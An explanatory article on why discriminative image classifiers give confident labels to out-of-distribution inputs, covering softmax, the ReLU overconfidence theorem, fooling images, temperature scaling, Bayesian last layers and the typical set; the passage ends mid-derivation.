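# Learning decision boundaries versus learning data distributions: why classifiers fail on anomalies absent from their training data

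## What is the difference between learning a boundary and learning a distribution?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the adjustable numbers (the parameters) in that arithmetic. From these examples, a classifier could learn where one class gives way to another, or what the inputs of each class are usually like. Knowing where the classes meet is enough to sort inputs into the listed classes, but not to notice an input that belongs to none of them.

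A network trained to classify photographs as cats or dogs has two outputs, a probability for "cat" and a probability for "dog", which always sum to one. It has no output for "neither", so it must divide the probability between cat and dog even for a photograph of an aeroplane, and nothing in the training prevents it from labelling the aeroplane a dog with 99% probability. Spigler (2017), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, reports the same mistake in a classifier trained only on handwritten 0s and 6s, which labels a 9 as a 6. Spigler also trained a network to tell apart points from three thin rings in a plane. The rings cover very little of the plane, but the network divided all of it into three regions, so every point got a ring's label, however far it was from any ring.

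### The two kinds of model

A discriminative model estimates p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x. A generative model estimates how the inputs are distributed, either overall, p(x), or within each class, p(x|y). It is called generative because one can draw samples from it, so a good generative model of dog photographs could produce new ones. For continuous inputs, p(x) is a density, the probability per unit of volume at a point. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's predicted label changes.

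The usual neural classifier is a discriminative model. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture course, sets out how it arrives at its probabilities. The layers of the network turn the input into a vector of activations just before the output layer, z, called the features. The output layer then computes one weighted sum of the features for each class, ℓ_k = w_k · z. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales them to sum to one:

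p(y = k | x) = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

Softmax confidence is the largest of the resulting probabilities. If the aeroplane gets a logit of 1 for "cat" and 6 for "dog", the classifier labels it "dog" with a softmax confidence of 99.3%. Logits of −50 and −45 would give the same confidence, because softmax depends only on the difference between them.

### How the density of the input drops out

Bayes' rule connects the two kinds of model:

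p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is the prior, the share of each class in the source, and p(x) is the density of the input over all classes together. Now divide the rule for "dog" by the rule for "cat":

p(dog|x) / p(cat|x) = [p(x|dog) p(dog)] / [p(x|cat) p(cat)]

The term p(x) cancels because it is the denominator of both probabilities. With two classes, this ratio determines both probabilities, and with more classes, the ratios between pairs determine them all. A picture of an aeroplane is extremely improbable as a picture of either a dog or a cat, but the classifier's output depends only on which of the two is less improbable, and by what factor.

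Training does not put the lost term back. Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, write the probability of an input and its label as a product of two factors with separate parameters:

p(x, y | θ, θ̃) = p(y | x, θ) · p(x | θ̃)

If nothing links θ to θ̃ in advance, fitting the model splits into two independent problems. The best θ depends only on how labels relate to inputs, and θ̃ has no effect on any prediction. Unlabelled data carry information only about p(x), so they play no role in fitting a discriminative model. A million unlabelled photographs of cats and dogs would show in detail what ordinary pictures from this source look like, but this kind of training would not use them. The training inputs still matter in a weaker sense, because the fit tends to be good where examples are plentiful and the data barely constrain it elsewhere. But the model's output does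 not show which of these regions an input came from.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the input is a single number and there are two equally common classes. The left-hand class follows N(−2, 1), a bell curve with mean −2 and variance 1, and the right-hand class follows N(2, 1). The logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities, the log-odds, is

[(x + 2)² − (x − 2)²] / 2 = 4x

so a perfect classifier gives the right-hand class a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−4x)). Its decision boundary is the point x = 0. The density of the input is the average of the two bell curves.

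| Input x | Probability of the right-hand class | Density of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.054 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1 minus 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0022 |
| 20 | 1 minus 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁷² |

Confidence and density both rise between x = 0 and x = 2, but beyond 2 confidence keeps rising while density falls. Confidence therefore doesn't measure how ordinary an input is, though it might seem to between 0 and 2. At x = 0, the classifier is only 50% confident about an input that turns up fairly often. At x = 20, it is almost certain, even though the density is about 10⁻⁷¹, so low that the classifier should never encounter such an input.

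Suppose instead that the left-hand class follows N(−18, 9) and the right-hand class N(18, 9). The log-odds are [(x + 18)² − (x − 18)²] / 18, which is again 4x, so the best classifier is the same function as before. But the density is now 0.053 at x = 20 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at x = 0, so x = 20 has become the common input and x = 0 the nearly impossible one. Nobody could tell from the classifier which pair of classes it came from. Infinitely many other distributions also give this classifier, since it is the best one for any input density if the probability of the right-hand label is 1 / (1 + e^(−4x)).

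### Why learn only the boundary?

The classic argument comes from Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, who advises in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (2000) that someone with limited data should "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". Density estimation is the more general problem, because a person who knows the densities can answer almost any statistical question about the data, including which class an input belongs to. It is also much harder, and Vapnik calls it ill-posed, meaning that small errors in the data can produce large errors in the answer.

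His example uses two classes that follow bell curves in n dimensions. Building the classifier from the densities requires estimating two mean vectors and two n-by-n covariance matrices (tables of how the inputs vary together), and the resulting boundary has n(n + 3)/2 coefficients. A straight boundary needs only about n. With 256 inputs, the first boundary has 33,152 coefficients and the straight one has about 256.

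A generative model can also be wrong about the shape of the data and therefore put the boundary in the wrong place. Bishop and Lasserre showed this with a small example. They drew 200 points from each of two horizontally stretched classes, labelled only two points per class, and fitted a model that assumed round classes. The fully generative fit put the boundary at right angles to the correct one. The discriminative fit did not use the 396 unlabelled points, which contained the evidence that the classes were stretched. A compromise between the two gave the best results.

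*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) tests the common belief that discriminative classifiers are almost always better than generative ones. It compares logistic regression, a discriminative model that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, with naive Bayes, a generative model that treats the inputs as independent of one another once the class is known. Both models produce straight boundaries, so the comparison isolates the effect of fitting the boundary directly rather than fitting the distribution of the data.

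Ng and Jordan proved that with unlimited data the error of logistic regression is no higher than that of naive Bayes. Both learn a straight boundary, but only logistic regression (in the version they analysed, which minimises classification mistakes directly) is guaranteed to converge on the best one. However, it may need a number of examples proportional to n, the number of inputs, to do so. The parameters of naive Bayes settle after a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of n, and under further conditions its error does too. It is enough, for example, that the independence assumption holds and that most of the inputs carry some information about the class. So naive Bayes, the generative model, can be more accurate on small training sets and less accurate on large ones. Experiments on 15 public datasets mostly supported this, and the cases where logistic regression never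 caught up were mainly very small datasets. In *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, Xue and Titterington later used experiments and simulations to question whether there are two distinct regimes.

For anomalies, the outcome of that dispute matters less than how both sides measured error, which was on new inputs from the same source as the training data. Those inputs never include an aeroplane, so a model loses nothing by discarding p(x). Vapnik's advice is to solve the problem one actually has, and if that problem includes rejecting aeroplanes, some knowledge of how the inputs are distributed is part of the problem rather than an intermediate step. Yin (2022) notes in *Generative Robust Classification* that the class distributions may contain a lot of structure that has little effect on the label, but that a model of them is useful for detecting inputs from other sources.

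Detecting anomalies may not require estimating a full density. Dietterich applies Vapnik's principle a second time and points to methods that learn only a surface enclosing most of the training data, such as the one-class support vector machine. But in a benchmark he reports of eight detectors on 11,888 small datasets, the two methods of this kind came last. The best performers were a method based on the distance to the nearest training examples and one that measures how easily random cuts isolate a point.

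### Three reasons to doubt a label

A classifier's answer can deserve doubt for quite different reasons, and only one of them has to do with anomalies.

The input may lie between the classes, like x = 0 in the example or a blurred photograph that could show a small dog or a large cat. Low confidence is then correct, and rejecting inputs with confidence below 90% works well. In the example, this rule rejects inputs between about −0.55 and 0.55, roughly 7% of what the source produces, but it accepts x = 20 because the confidence there is far above 90%.

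Noisy labels can lower a classifier's confidence. If annotators had swapped one label in five at random, a classifier that modelled the labels perfectly would give the right-hand class a probability of about 80% both at x = 2, in the middle of that class, and at x = 20. The probability is below 100% because of the annotators' mistakes, regardless of how unusual the input is.

The input may instead be unlike the training data, as the aeroplane is. Dietterich distinguishes between regions where training examples are scarce, such as a rare breed of dog, and classes absent from the training data, such as the aeroplane. Here, an anomaly is an input from a source or class absent from the training data. The literature calls such an input "out-of-distribution", or OOD, and calls a normal input, one from the same source as the training data, "in-distribution". The rare dog is therefore a normal input,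 though a detector may well flag it. Near anomalies, which closely resemble the known classes, are harder to detect than far anomalies, which clearly do not. For example, a wolf is a harder case for the cat-and-dog network than an aeroplane.

Dietterich's example is a system that judges the health of streams from photographs of the insects in them. It sorted specimens into 54 classes with about 90% accuracy. But the United States has about 1,200 freshwater insect species, and field samples also contain pebbles, leaves and rubbish. A simple estimate in 2011 put the equal error rate for detecting new classes at 20%, meaning that a detector would miss a fifth of the unknown specimens if it were set to reject a fifth of the known ones. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was not usable until someone solved this problem.

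### How researchers score a detector

A detector gives each input a single number, called an anomaly score, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Two measures of detector quality are common in the literature. AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 is the share of anomalies that the detector accepts as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. Dietterich recommends a similarly named measure for safety, but it sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and measures the false alarms.

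The two bell curves at −2 and 2 show how much the choice of score can matter. If the anomalies follow N(6, 1), beyond the right-hand class, a detector that flags low softmax confidence has an AUROC of about 0.002, far worse than guessing, and an FPR@95 of practically 100%. A detector that flags low density has an AUROC above 0.99 and an FPR@95 of about 1%.

These results depend largely on where the anomalies are. If they had all been at x = 0, confidence would have scored a perfect AUROC of 1 and density about 0.95. The example also favors density by supplying its exact formula. For photographs, we have to estimate p(x) from examples, in thousands of dimensions. Even a correct density is not quite the same as typicality, the degree to which an input resembles what the source usually produces.

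## Why is a classifier confident about inputs unlike any it was trained on?

A cat-and-dog classifier shown an aeroplane often gives one class nearly all of the probability, even though it could give each class 50%. This happens because softmax makes the probabilities of the known classes add up to one, and because the logits that go into softmax tend to keep growing as inputs move away from the training data.

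### The known classes share a total of one

With K classes, softmax confidence cannot fall below 1/K, which is 50% for two classes and 10% for ten. A classifier only reaches this minimum when all its logits are equal. With two classes, a gap of 2.2 between the logits gives 90% confidence, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. A picture that could equally well show any of the classes should also get the minimum, so even that output doesn't mean that an input belongs to none of them.

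Training favours a wide gap between the correct label's score and the other scores. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and widening the gap always lowers it. With two classes, the loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The loss has no term for inputs unlike the training data. If some property of trucks produces a wide gap, anything else with that property is likely to get a wide gap too.

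In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on photographs of cars and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network labelled dogs as trucks, and its confidence on them was almost indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

The dogs had to get a vehicle label because the probabilities of the vehicle classes must sum to one. This doesn't explain the high confidence, since the logits could have been equal, which would have given every class the same probability.

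### Far from the data, the logits keep growing

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks built from weighted sums, pooling and ReLU units are almost always confident far from the data. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.

As long as the pattern of active and inactive units stays the same, the whole network reduces to one matrix and one offset:

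f(x) = Vx + a

V has one row for each class. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region with flat sides. There are finitely many patterns, so finitely many regions cover the whole input space, and the network is "piecewise affine".

According to the theorem, if no region's matrix V has two identical rows, then for almost every input x, the softmax confidence at αx tends to 1 as the scaling factor α goes to infinity.

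The first step of the proof is to show that the ray from the origin through x eventually stays in one region. Each region is convex, so if the ray left a region and later came back, that region would also contain the stretch in between, which is a contradiction. The ray therefore enters each region at most once, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

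Inside that last region, the logit of class k is a straight line in α:

f_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

Here v_k is the row of V for class k. Let k* be the class with the steepest line. Its probability is

1 / (1 + Σ_{l≠k*} exp[α (v_l − v_k*) · x + a_l − a_k*])

Every (v_l − v_k*) · x is negative, so each exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, and the probability tends to 1.

Suppose the logits along a ray are 2α + 1 for class A and 1.5α + 4 for class B. At α = 1, the classifier chooses B with 92% confidence because B's offset is larger. The two classes tie at α = 6. The classifier then chooses A with 88% confidence at α = 10 and 99.9% at α = 20. As α increases further, A's logit exceeds B's by an ever larger margin because its slope is steeper, while the difference in offsets stays fixed.

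The words "almost every" exclude directions in which two classes tie exactly for the steepest slope. The condition on V excludes regions where the logits of two classes differ only by a constant, because those classes could share the probability however far out the input lies. Hein and colleagues consider such a constant difference hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant, and they point out that nobody knows how to enforce it during training.

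A more important limit is that the theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound, whereas pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no photograph is arbitrarily far away. Hein and colleagues tested whether the effect persists for images. They multiplied images of uniform random noise by growing factors until an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They then moved the results back into the permitted range of pixel values. The digit network still gave 98.7% of these images a confidence above 95%, and the CIFAR-10 network did so for 99.9%. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, but scaling inputs as it describes is evidently a good way to find confident mistakes within the permitted range.

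### A classifier that becomes unsure far away

Softmax does not make high confidence inevitable. Hein and colleagues proved a second theorem, about radial basis function networks, which compute their logits from distances to the training examples:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²)

Each training example x_l adds a term to the logits that shrinks as the input moves away from x_l, at a rate set by γ. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so each class gets a probability of about 1/K.

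The theorem also specifies how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example, and let A be the largest total difference in bump heights between any two classes. Every probability is within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, a distance of about 2.6 is enough to keep every probability between 9% and 11%. Hein and colleagues described getting the same guarantee for a class of neural networks as an important open problem.

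A classifier's high confidence in a label can be correct even far from the training data. In the earlier example with two bell curves, a perfect classifier gives one class a probability of almost 100% at x = 20. A radial basis function network with narrow bumps would give about 50% there, which is a worse estimate of p(y|x) but a much more useful warning that the input is unusual.

### Images made to fool a network

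Researchers had found confident mistakes on images before anyone proved the theorem. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to search for images that a network would classify with high confidence. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring image so far for each class, changes one of them at random, and stores the new image for any class in which it scores higher than the current one. They tested a version of LeNet trained on MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of 2012 trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes.

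In some runs the algorithm changed individual pixels, which produced images like television static. In others it changed a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns. With both methods, the digit network's median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, though the images looked nothing like digits.

AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was only 21.6%, although the images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. The regular patterns fooled it much more effectively, with a median confidence of 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about the same as its confidence on real photographs.

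Many of the patterns contain fragments of the object. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combines orange with the blue of water. The search only has to produce features that distinguish the class from the others, not a whole object. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the region a discriminative model assigns to a class can be far larger than the part its training examples occupy, so an image can lie deep inside the region and still resemble none of them. They expected a generative model to give such images a low p(x), but the generative models of the time did not work well on ImageNet, so this remained a hypothesis.

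"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" also reports retraining the networks with the fooling images as an extra class. After 15 rounds of retraining the digit network, evolution still found new images that fooled it with 99.99% confidence. For AlexNet, one round with 9,000 fooling images lowered the median confidence of newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn with the same kind of formula into the "fooling" class. It had learned to recognise the drawing technique rather than unfamiliar images in general.

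All of these images came from a deliberate search. They prove that confident mistakes exist and are easy to find, but not that an ordinary photograph of something new will cause one.

### Ordinary images from other sources

That requires testing networks on images that nobody has optimised. Hein and colleagues trained networks in the standard way on one dataset and measured their average softmax confidence on others. They made the noise images in the table by blurring random or shuffled pixels.

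| Training images | Confidence on own test images | Foreign images | Confidence on foreign images | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | Clothing | 65.4% | 0.97 | 12% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 0.88 | 37% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | CIFAR-10 photographs | 73.2% | 0.94 | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | House numbers | 80.0% | 0.85 | 78% |
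| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | Blurred noise | 82.5% | 0.83 | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (100 classes) | 75.1% | House numbers | 57.0% | 0.71 | 87% |

These confidences are much too high for inputs that belong to none of the classes. A network that treated all ten classes as equally likely would have a confidence of 10%. The CIFAR-10 network was more confident about noise than about house numbers, so confidence does not always fall as images become less like photographs.

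However, confidence is lower on the foreign images in every row. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel found in 2016 that anomalies tend to get lower softmax confidence than correctly classified normal inputs, and proposed confidence as a baseline detector. Every value in the AUROC column is well above 0.5, which supports their finding. Softmax confidence therefore helps distinguish anomalies from normal inputs, even though the classifier wasn't trained to do so. One plausible reason is that an unfamiliar image often has some features of several classes, which raise the logits for different classes.

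The confidence signal is often too weak to use alone. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepts 78% of the house numbers. An adversary can also eliminate the signal. When Hein and colleagues altered the noise images to raise each network's confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence reached 100% for all four networks and AUROC fell below 0.04. They reduced these errors by training on noise images, an approach related to outlier exposure, which a later section covers.

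### What newer networks do

Li and colleagues tested how well softmax confidence detects anomalies in 14 networks more recent than AlexNet and LeNet, using ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the normal inputs. The anomalies came from ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of objects outside those classes; a collection of textures; and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. When the detector accepted 95% of normal images, it also accepted an average of 66.5% of the anomalies as normal.

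Newer and larger networks did better. ResNet-18, a fairly small network, accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD, 71% of the textures and 74% of iNaturalist. The largest network, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, accepted 56%, 48% and 45%. In a wider comparison of 54 networks, detection generally improved with accuracy on ImageNet. Some of this improvement may come from pretraining data that resemble the anomalies. Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. Those networks may have seen similar images during pretraining, so the ImageNet-OOD images are anomalies only in the sense that they fit none of the 1,000 labels.

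Several of the 14 networks are transformers, which multiply quantities computed from the input by one another, so they are not piecewise affine and the theorem about ReLU networks does not cover them. They still accept about half or more of the anomalies in most of these tests, so growth along rays to infinity cannot be the whole explanation. For ordinary photographs, the features an anomaly shares with a known class probably matter more.

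For example, confidence and three related scores did no better than chance at distinguishing striped textures from normal images. The striped images lay far from the decision boundary, and their confidences overlapped with those of normal images.

Classifiers can also have low confidence on normal inputs. Many normal ImageNet photographs show several objects, so networks have low confidence in any single label. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the confidence-based scores had an AUROC of just 0.6 or so.

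### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, a popular correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Practitioners choose T so that the probabilities match the network's accuracy on held-out normal data as closely as possible. If T is greater than 1, the gaps between logits shrink and confidence falls.

Temperature scaling does not help far from the training data, because dividing every logit by the same number does not change which line is steepest. In the example with classes A and B, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence at α = 20 from 99.9% to 97%, but at α = 50 the confidence is still above 99.99%. For any fixed temperature, the confidence approaches 1 as α grows.

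With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change which inputs look most suspicious, because confidence depends only on the size of the gap, and dividing all gaps by T preserves their order. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, tested this on pairs of classes, using noise images multiplied by 100 as the anomalies. On a pair from CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.11 with and without temperature scaling. On a pair of digits, it rose from 0.002 to 0.45, which is still below chance. The rise probably occurred because almost every confidence had rounded to 100%, leaving many ties. With more classes, temperature scaling can change the order, but it had only a tiny effect on real images in their experiments.

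### Averaging over plausible weights

Training produces one set of weights, although many others would fit the data about as well. Networks with these different weights tend to agree near the training examples, because they all have to fit them, but may disagree elsewhere. Averaging their predictions lowers confidence where they disagree. An ensemble averages the predictions of a handful of separately trained networks, while a Bayesian neural network averages over a probability distribution on the weights.

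The theorem about rays implies that, far along a ray, each network in a ReLU ensemble gives some class a probability of nearly 100%. The ensemble's average probability for a class therefore approaches the share of networks that chose it. With five networks, the top class would get about 60% if they split three to two and nearly 100% if they all agreed.

Different networks often give the same label to an anomaly. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns for one ImageNet network, then showed them to a second network with the same design but different random starting weights. The second network gave 64% of the patterns the same label as the first. They also evolved patterns against the averaged predictions of three networks with different designs. After 4,000 generations, this ensemble was at least 90% confident about the patterns for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

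Kristiadi and colleagues analysed the Bayesian approach for two classes. In the simplest version, only the last layer's weights w have a distribution, a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ. For an input with features φ, the logit w · φ then also follows a bell curve, with mean μ · φ and variance φᵀΣφ. Averaging the probability over this curve gives approximately 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where

z = μ · φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

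Far along a ray, the features grow in proportion to the distance, and so does the numerator. The variance grows with the square of the distance, so its square root in the denominator also grows in proportion to the distance. The ratio therefore approaches a constant, and confidence stays below 100%. The decision boundary does not move, because z is zero exactly when μ · φ is zero, so the classifier keeps its accuracy.

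Suppose there is a single feature φ, whose weight has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. An ordinary classifier would be 99.3% confident at φ = 5 and practically certain at φ = 100. The Bayesian one would be 93.6% confident at φ = 5 and never exceed about 96%. If the standard deviation were 2, that limit would be about 69%. The Bayesian method therefore guarantees a limit on confidence, but how low the limit is depends on the spread of the weights.

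Kristiadi and colleagues mostly obtained the bell curve from a Laplace approximation, which centres it on the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where changing them barely affects the fit. This requires no retraining. When they applied it to only the last layer, predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. The theory covers only two classes, but they also tested the method with more. The table shows AUROC. The far-away anomalies are noise multiplied by 2,000.

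| Training images | Anomalies | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.920 |
| Handwritten digits | Far-away noise | 0.001 | 0.068 | 0.096 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-away noise | 0.109 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.804 |
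| CIFAR-100 | Far-away noise | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.999 |

The Bayesian last layer did much better on far-away noise for the two sets of photographs, but it failed on digits, where its average confidence on the noise was 99.9%. A version that treated all layers as Bayesian raised AUROC on digits to 0.973, though it took 151 seconds to make its predictions on CIFAR-10.

The noise test also somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the spread of its weights was tuned to give low confidence on uniform noise, and the far-away anomalies are the same kind of noise on a larger scale.

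On real images the gains are small. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, AUROC rose from 0.958 with an ordinary network to 0.964. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.850 in earlier experiments by Hein and colleagues, so details of the network and its training made a far larger difference.

The remaining ceiling on confidence can still be too high, as the digits show. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) removes it by adding infinitely many more ReLU features, whose combined effect can be calculated without storing them. The variance of the logits then grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square, so the denominator outgrows the numerator and the network becomes maximally uncertain far from the data. Its predictions near the data are unaffected.

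### Bayesian networks with few training images

Averaging should help most when data are scarce, because many different weights then fit the data. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this with training sets of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 handwritten digits. The anomalies were pictures of clothing and three collections of letters and other characters. They scored each input by the entropy of its class probabilities. Entropy is high when the probabilities are evenly spread, so high entropy works much like low softmax confidence. For the Bayesian network, they averaged the probabilities over 500 samples of the weights before computing the entropy.

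They also tried mutual information, which measures only how much the predictions differ from one sample of the weights to another. It leaves out uncertainty that all the samples share, such as uncertainty about a badly written digit. The AUROC figures below are averages over the four sets of anomalies.

| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Bayesian | AUROC, ordinary entropy | AUROC, Bayesian entropy | AUROC, disagreement only |
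|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 95.2% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The Bayesian network was also the more accurate classifier, particularly with 500 images, which could account for some of its advantage at detecting anomalies. But with 5,000 images the two had almost the same accuracy, and that advantage was still large.

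The gain nearly vanished on CIFAR-10, where Raina and Schmah started both networks from weights pretrained on ImageNet and then trained them on 5,000 images. Average AUROC was 0.905 for the ordinary network and 0.912 for the Bayesian one. Disagreement alone reached only 0.687, which they attribute to an overly simple prior, the distribution assumed for the weights before training. Using a Bayesian network therefore does not guarantee a large gain, even when training data is scarce.

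### Does the uncertainty vanish as data accumulate?

Li and colleagues object that this approach measures the wrong thing. Uncertainty about the weights comes from having limited data. As normal data accumulate, fewer settings of the weights fit them, until in the limit only one remains plausible and there is nothing left to average. The uncertainty has then disappeared, even though dogs and aeroplanes are still anomalies for a classifier trained only on cars and trucks.

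To illustrate this, Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian last layer to the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, to sort images into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They used the same kind of Laplace approximation that Kristiadi and colleagues had recommended. As they added training images, the distribution over the weights visibly narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary classifier.

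This follows from the formula for z. In the example with a single feature, a standard deviation of 0.5 kept confidence below about 96%. With 25 times as many examples, the standard deviation would typically fall to about 0.1, and the limit on confidence would rise above 99.9999%.

The argument is strongest for a last layer on fixed features. Enough normal data determine that layer's weights in every direction the normal features occupy, and those weights also determine the output for anomalies whose features lie in the same directions. Normal data constrain a whole network far less. Two settings of its weights may give the same outputs for every normal image but different outputs for an aeroplane, and no number of normal images can rule out either setting. In principle, some useful differences between settings could remain even with unlimited normal data, but a practical method would have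 to find them, and a single bell curve around one set of trained weights may well miss them.

Raina and Schmah's digit experiments also showed the opposite trend, with detection from disagreement alone improving from 0.87 to 0.95 as the training set grew tenfold. This doesn't refute the objection, because the classifier was also improving over this range and 5,000 images is far from unlimited data. But it does show that more data doesn't always make Bayesian detection worse at the dataset sizes where people are most likely to use it.

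The other half of the objection does not depend on the amount of data. Plausible classifiers with different weights may make different predictions, but only about which known label to assign. If they all rely on features that dogs happen to share with trucks, they will all label the dog a truck, and averaging their predictions will leave the confidence as high as before.

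## What makes an input typical?

There are several ways to define a typical input, and they classify some inputs differently even when the exact distribution is known. Density is the obvious replacement for softmax confidence and disagreement between networks, neither of which measures how typical an input is. An input with a high p(x) should resemble what the source usually produces.

### Four definitions

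Under the simplest definition, an input x is typical if its density p(x) is above some threshold λ. Density has no natural scale, so λ has to be chosen some other way.

One way to set the boundary of typical inputs is to choose what share of normal inputs to accept, say 95%. That share doesn't determine the boundary, because infinitely many regions hold 95% of the probability, as *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) points out. For a standard bell curve, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95%, but so does everything above −1.64, and so does everything outside a narrow gap around zero. The smallest such region, called the minimum-volume set, consists of the points above a density threshold. Replacing any part of it with an outside region of equal probability would take more volume, because the density outside is lower. A density threshold that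 accepts 95% of normal inputs therefore accepts the same inputs as the minimum-volume set.

The typical set comes from information theory. The entropy H of a source is the average of −log p(x) over its inputs, and an input belongs to the typical set if its own value is close to that average:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

Unlike a density threshold, this rule also rejects inputs whose density is unusually high. The original definition applies to sequences of N independent draws and averages −log p(x) over the sequence. For large N, almost every such sequence is typical.

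A tail probability is the share of normal inputs that are at least as extreme as the observed input on a chosen statistic, such as the average brightness of an image. A detector might reject any input whose tail probability is below 5%.

In a 2017 case study for Stan, a statistical programming language, Bob Carpenter shows why the most probable outcome need not be typical. Suppose there are 100 trials, each with an 80% chance of success. The most probable sequence is 100 successes in a row, with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Any particular sequence with 80 successes is about a trillion times less probable, but there are about 5 × 10²⁰ of those sequences, so one of them comes up about 10% of the time. The number of successes is between 69 and 90 about 99% of the time.

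### A bell curve in 3,072 dimensions

The same thing happens with continuous inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate the typical set with a bell curve centred on a plain grey image. Samples from this source are grey images with independent noise added to every value, so they look like static. If each value is measured from grey, in standard deviations of the noise, the log density is

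log p(x) = −(d/2) log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

The probability density is highest at the grey image, where ‖x‖ = 0. For a sample, ‖x‖² is a sum of 3,072 squares that each average 1, so samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the grey image, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. More than 99.9% of samples are at a distance between 53 and 58.

The grey image's log density is d/2 = 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm) above the average for samples, so its density is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher. Yet the chance that a sample lies within half the usual distance of the grey image is below 10⁻⁴²⁴.

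The reason is volume. Probability is density times volume, and the volume of a ball grows with the radius to the power d. Moving from the usual distance to half of it raises the density by a factor of about 10⁵⁰⁰, but the ball inside that radius has about 10⁹²⁵ times less volume. The density of the distance r itself is proportional to

r^(d−1) · exp(−r²/2)

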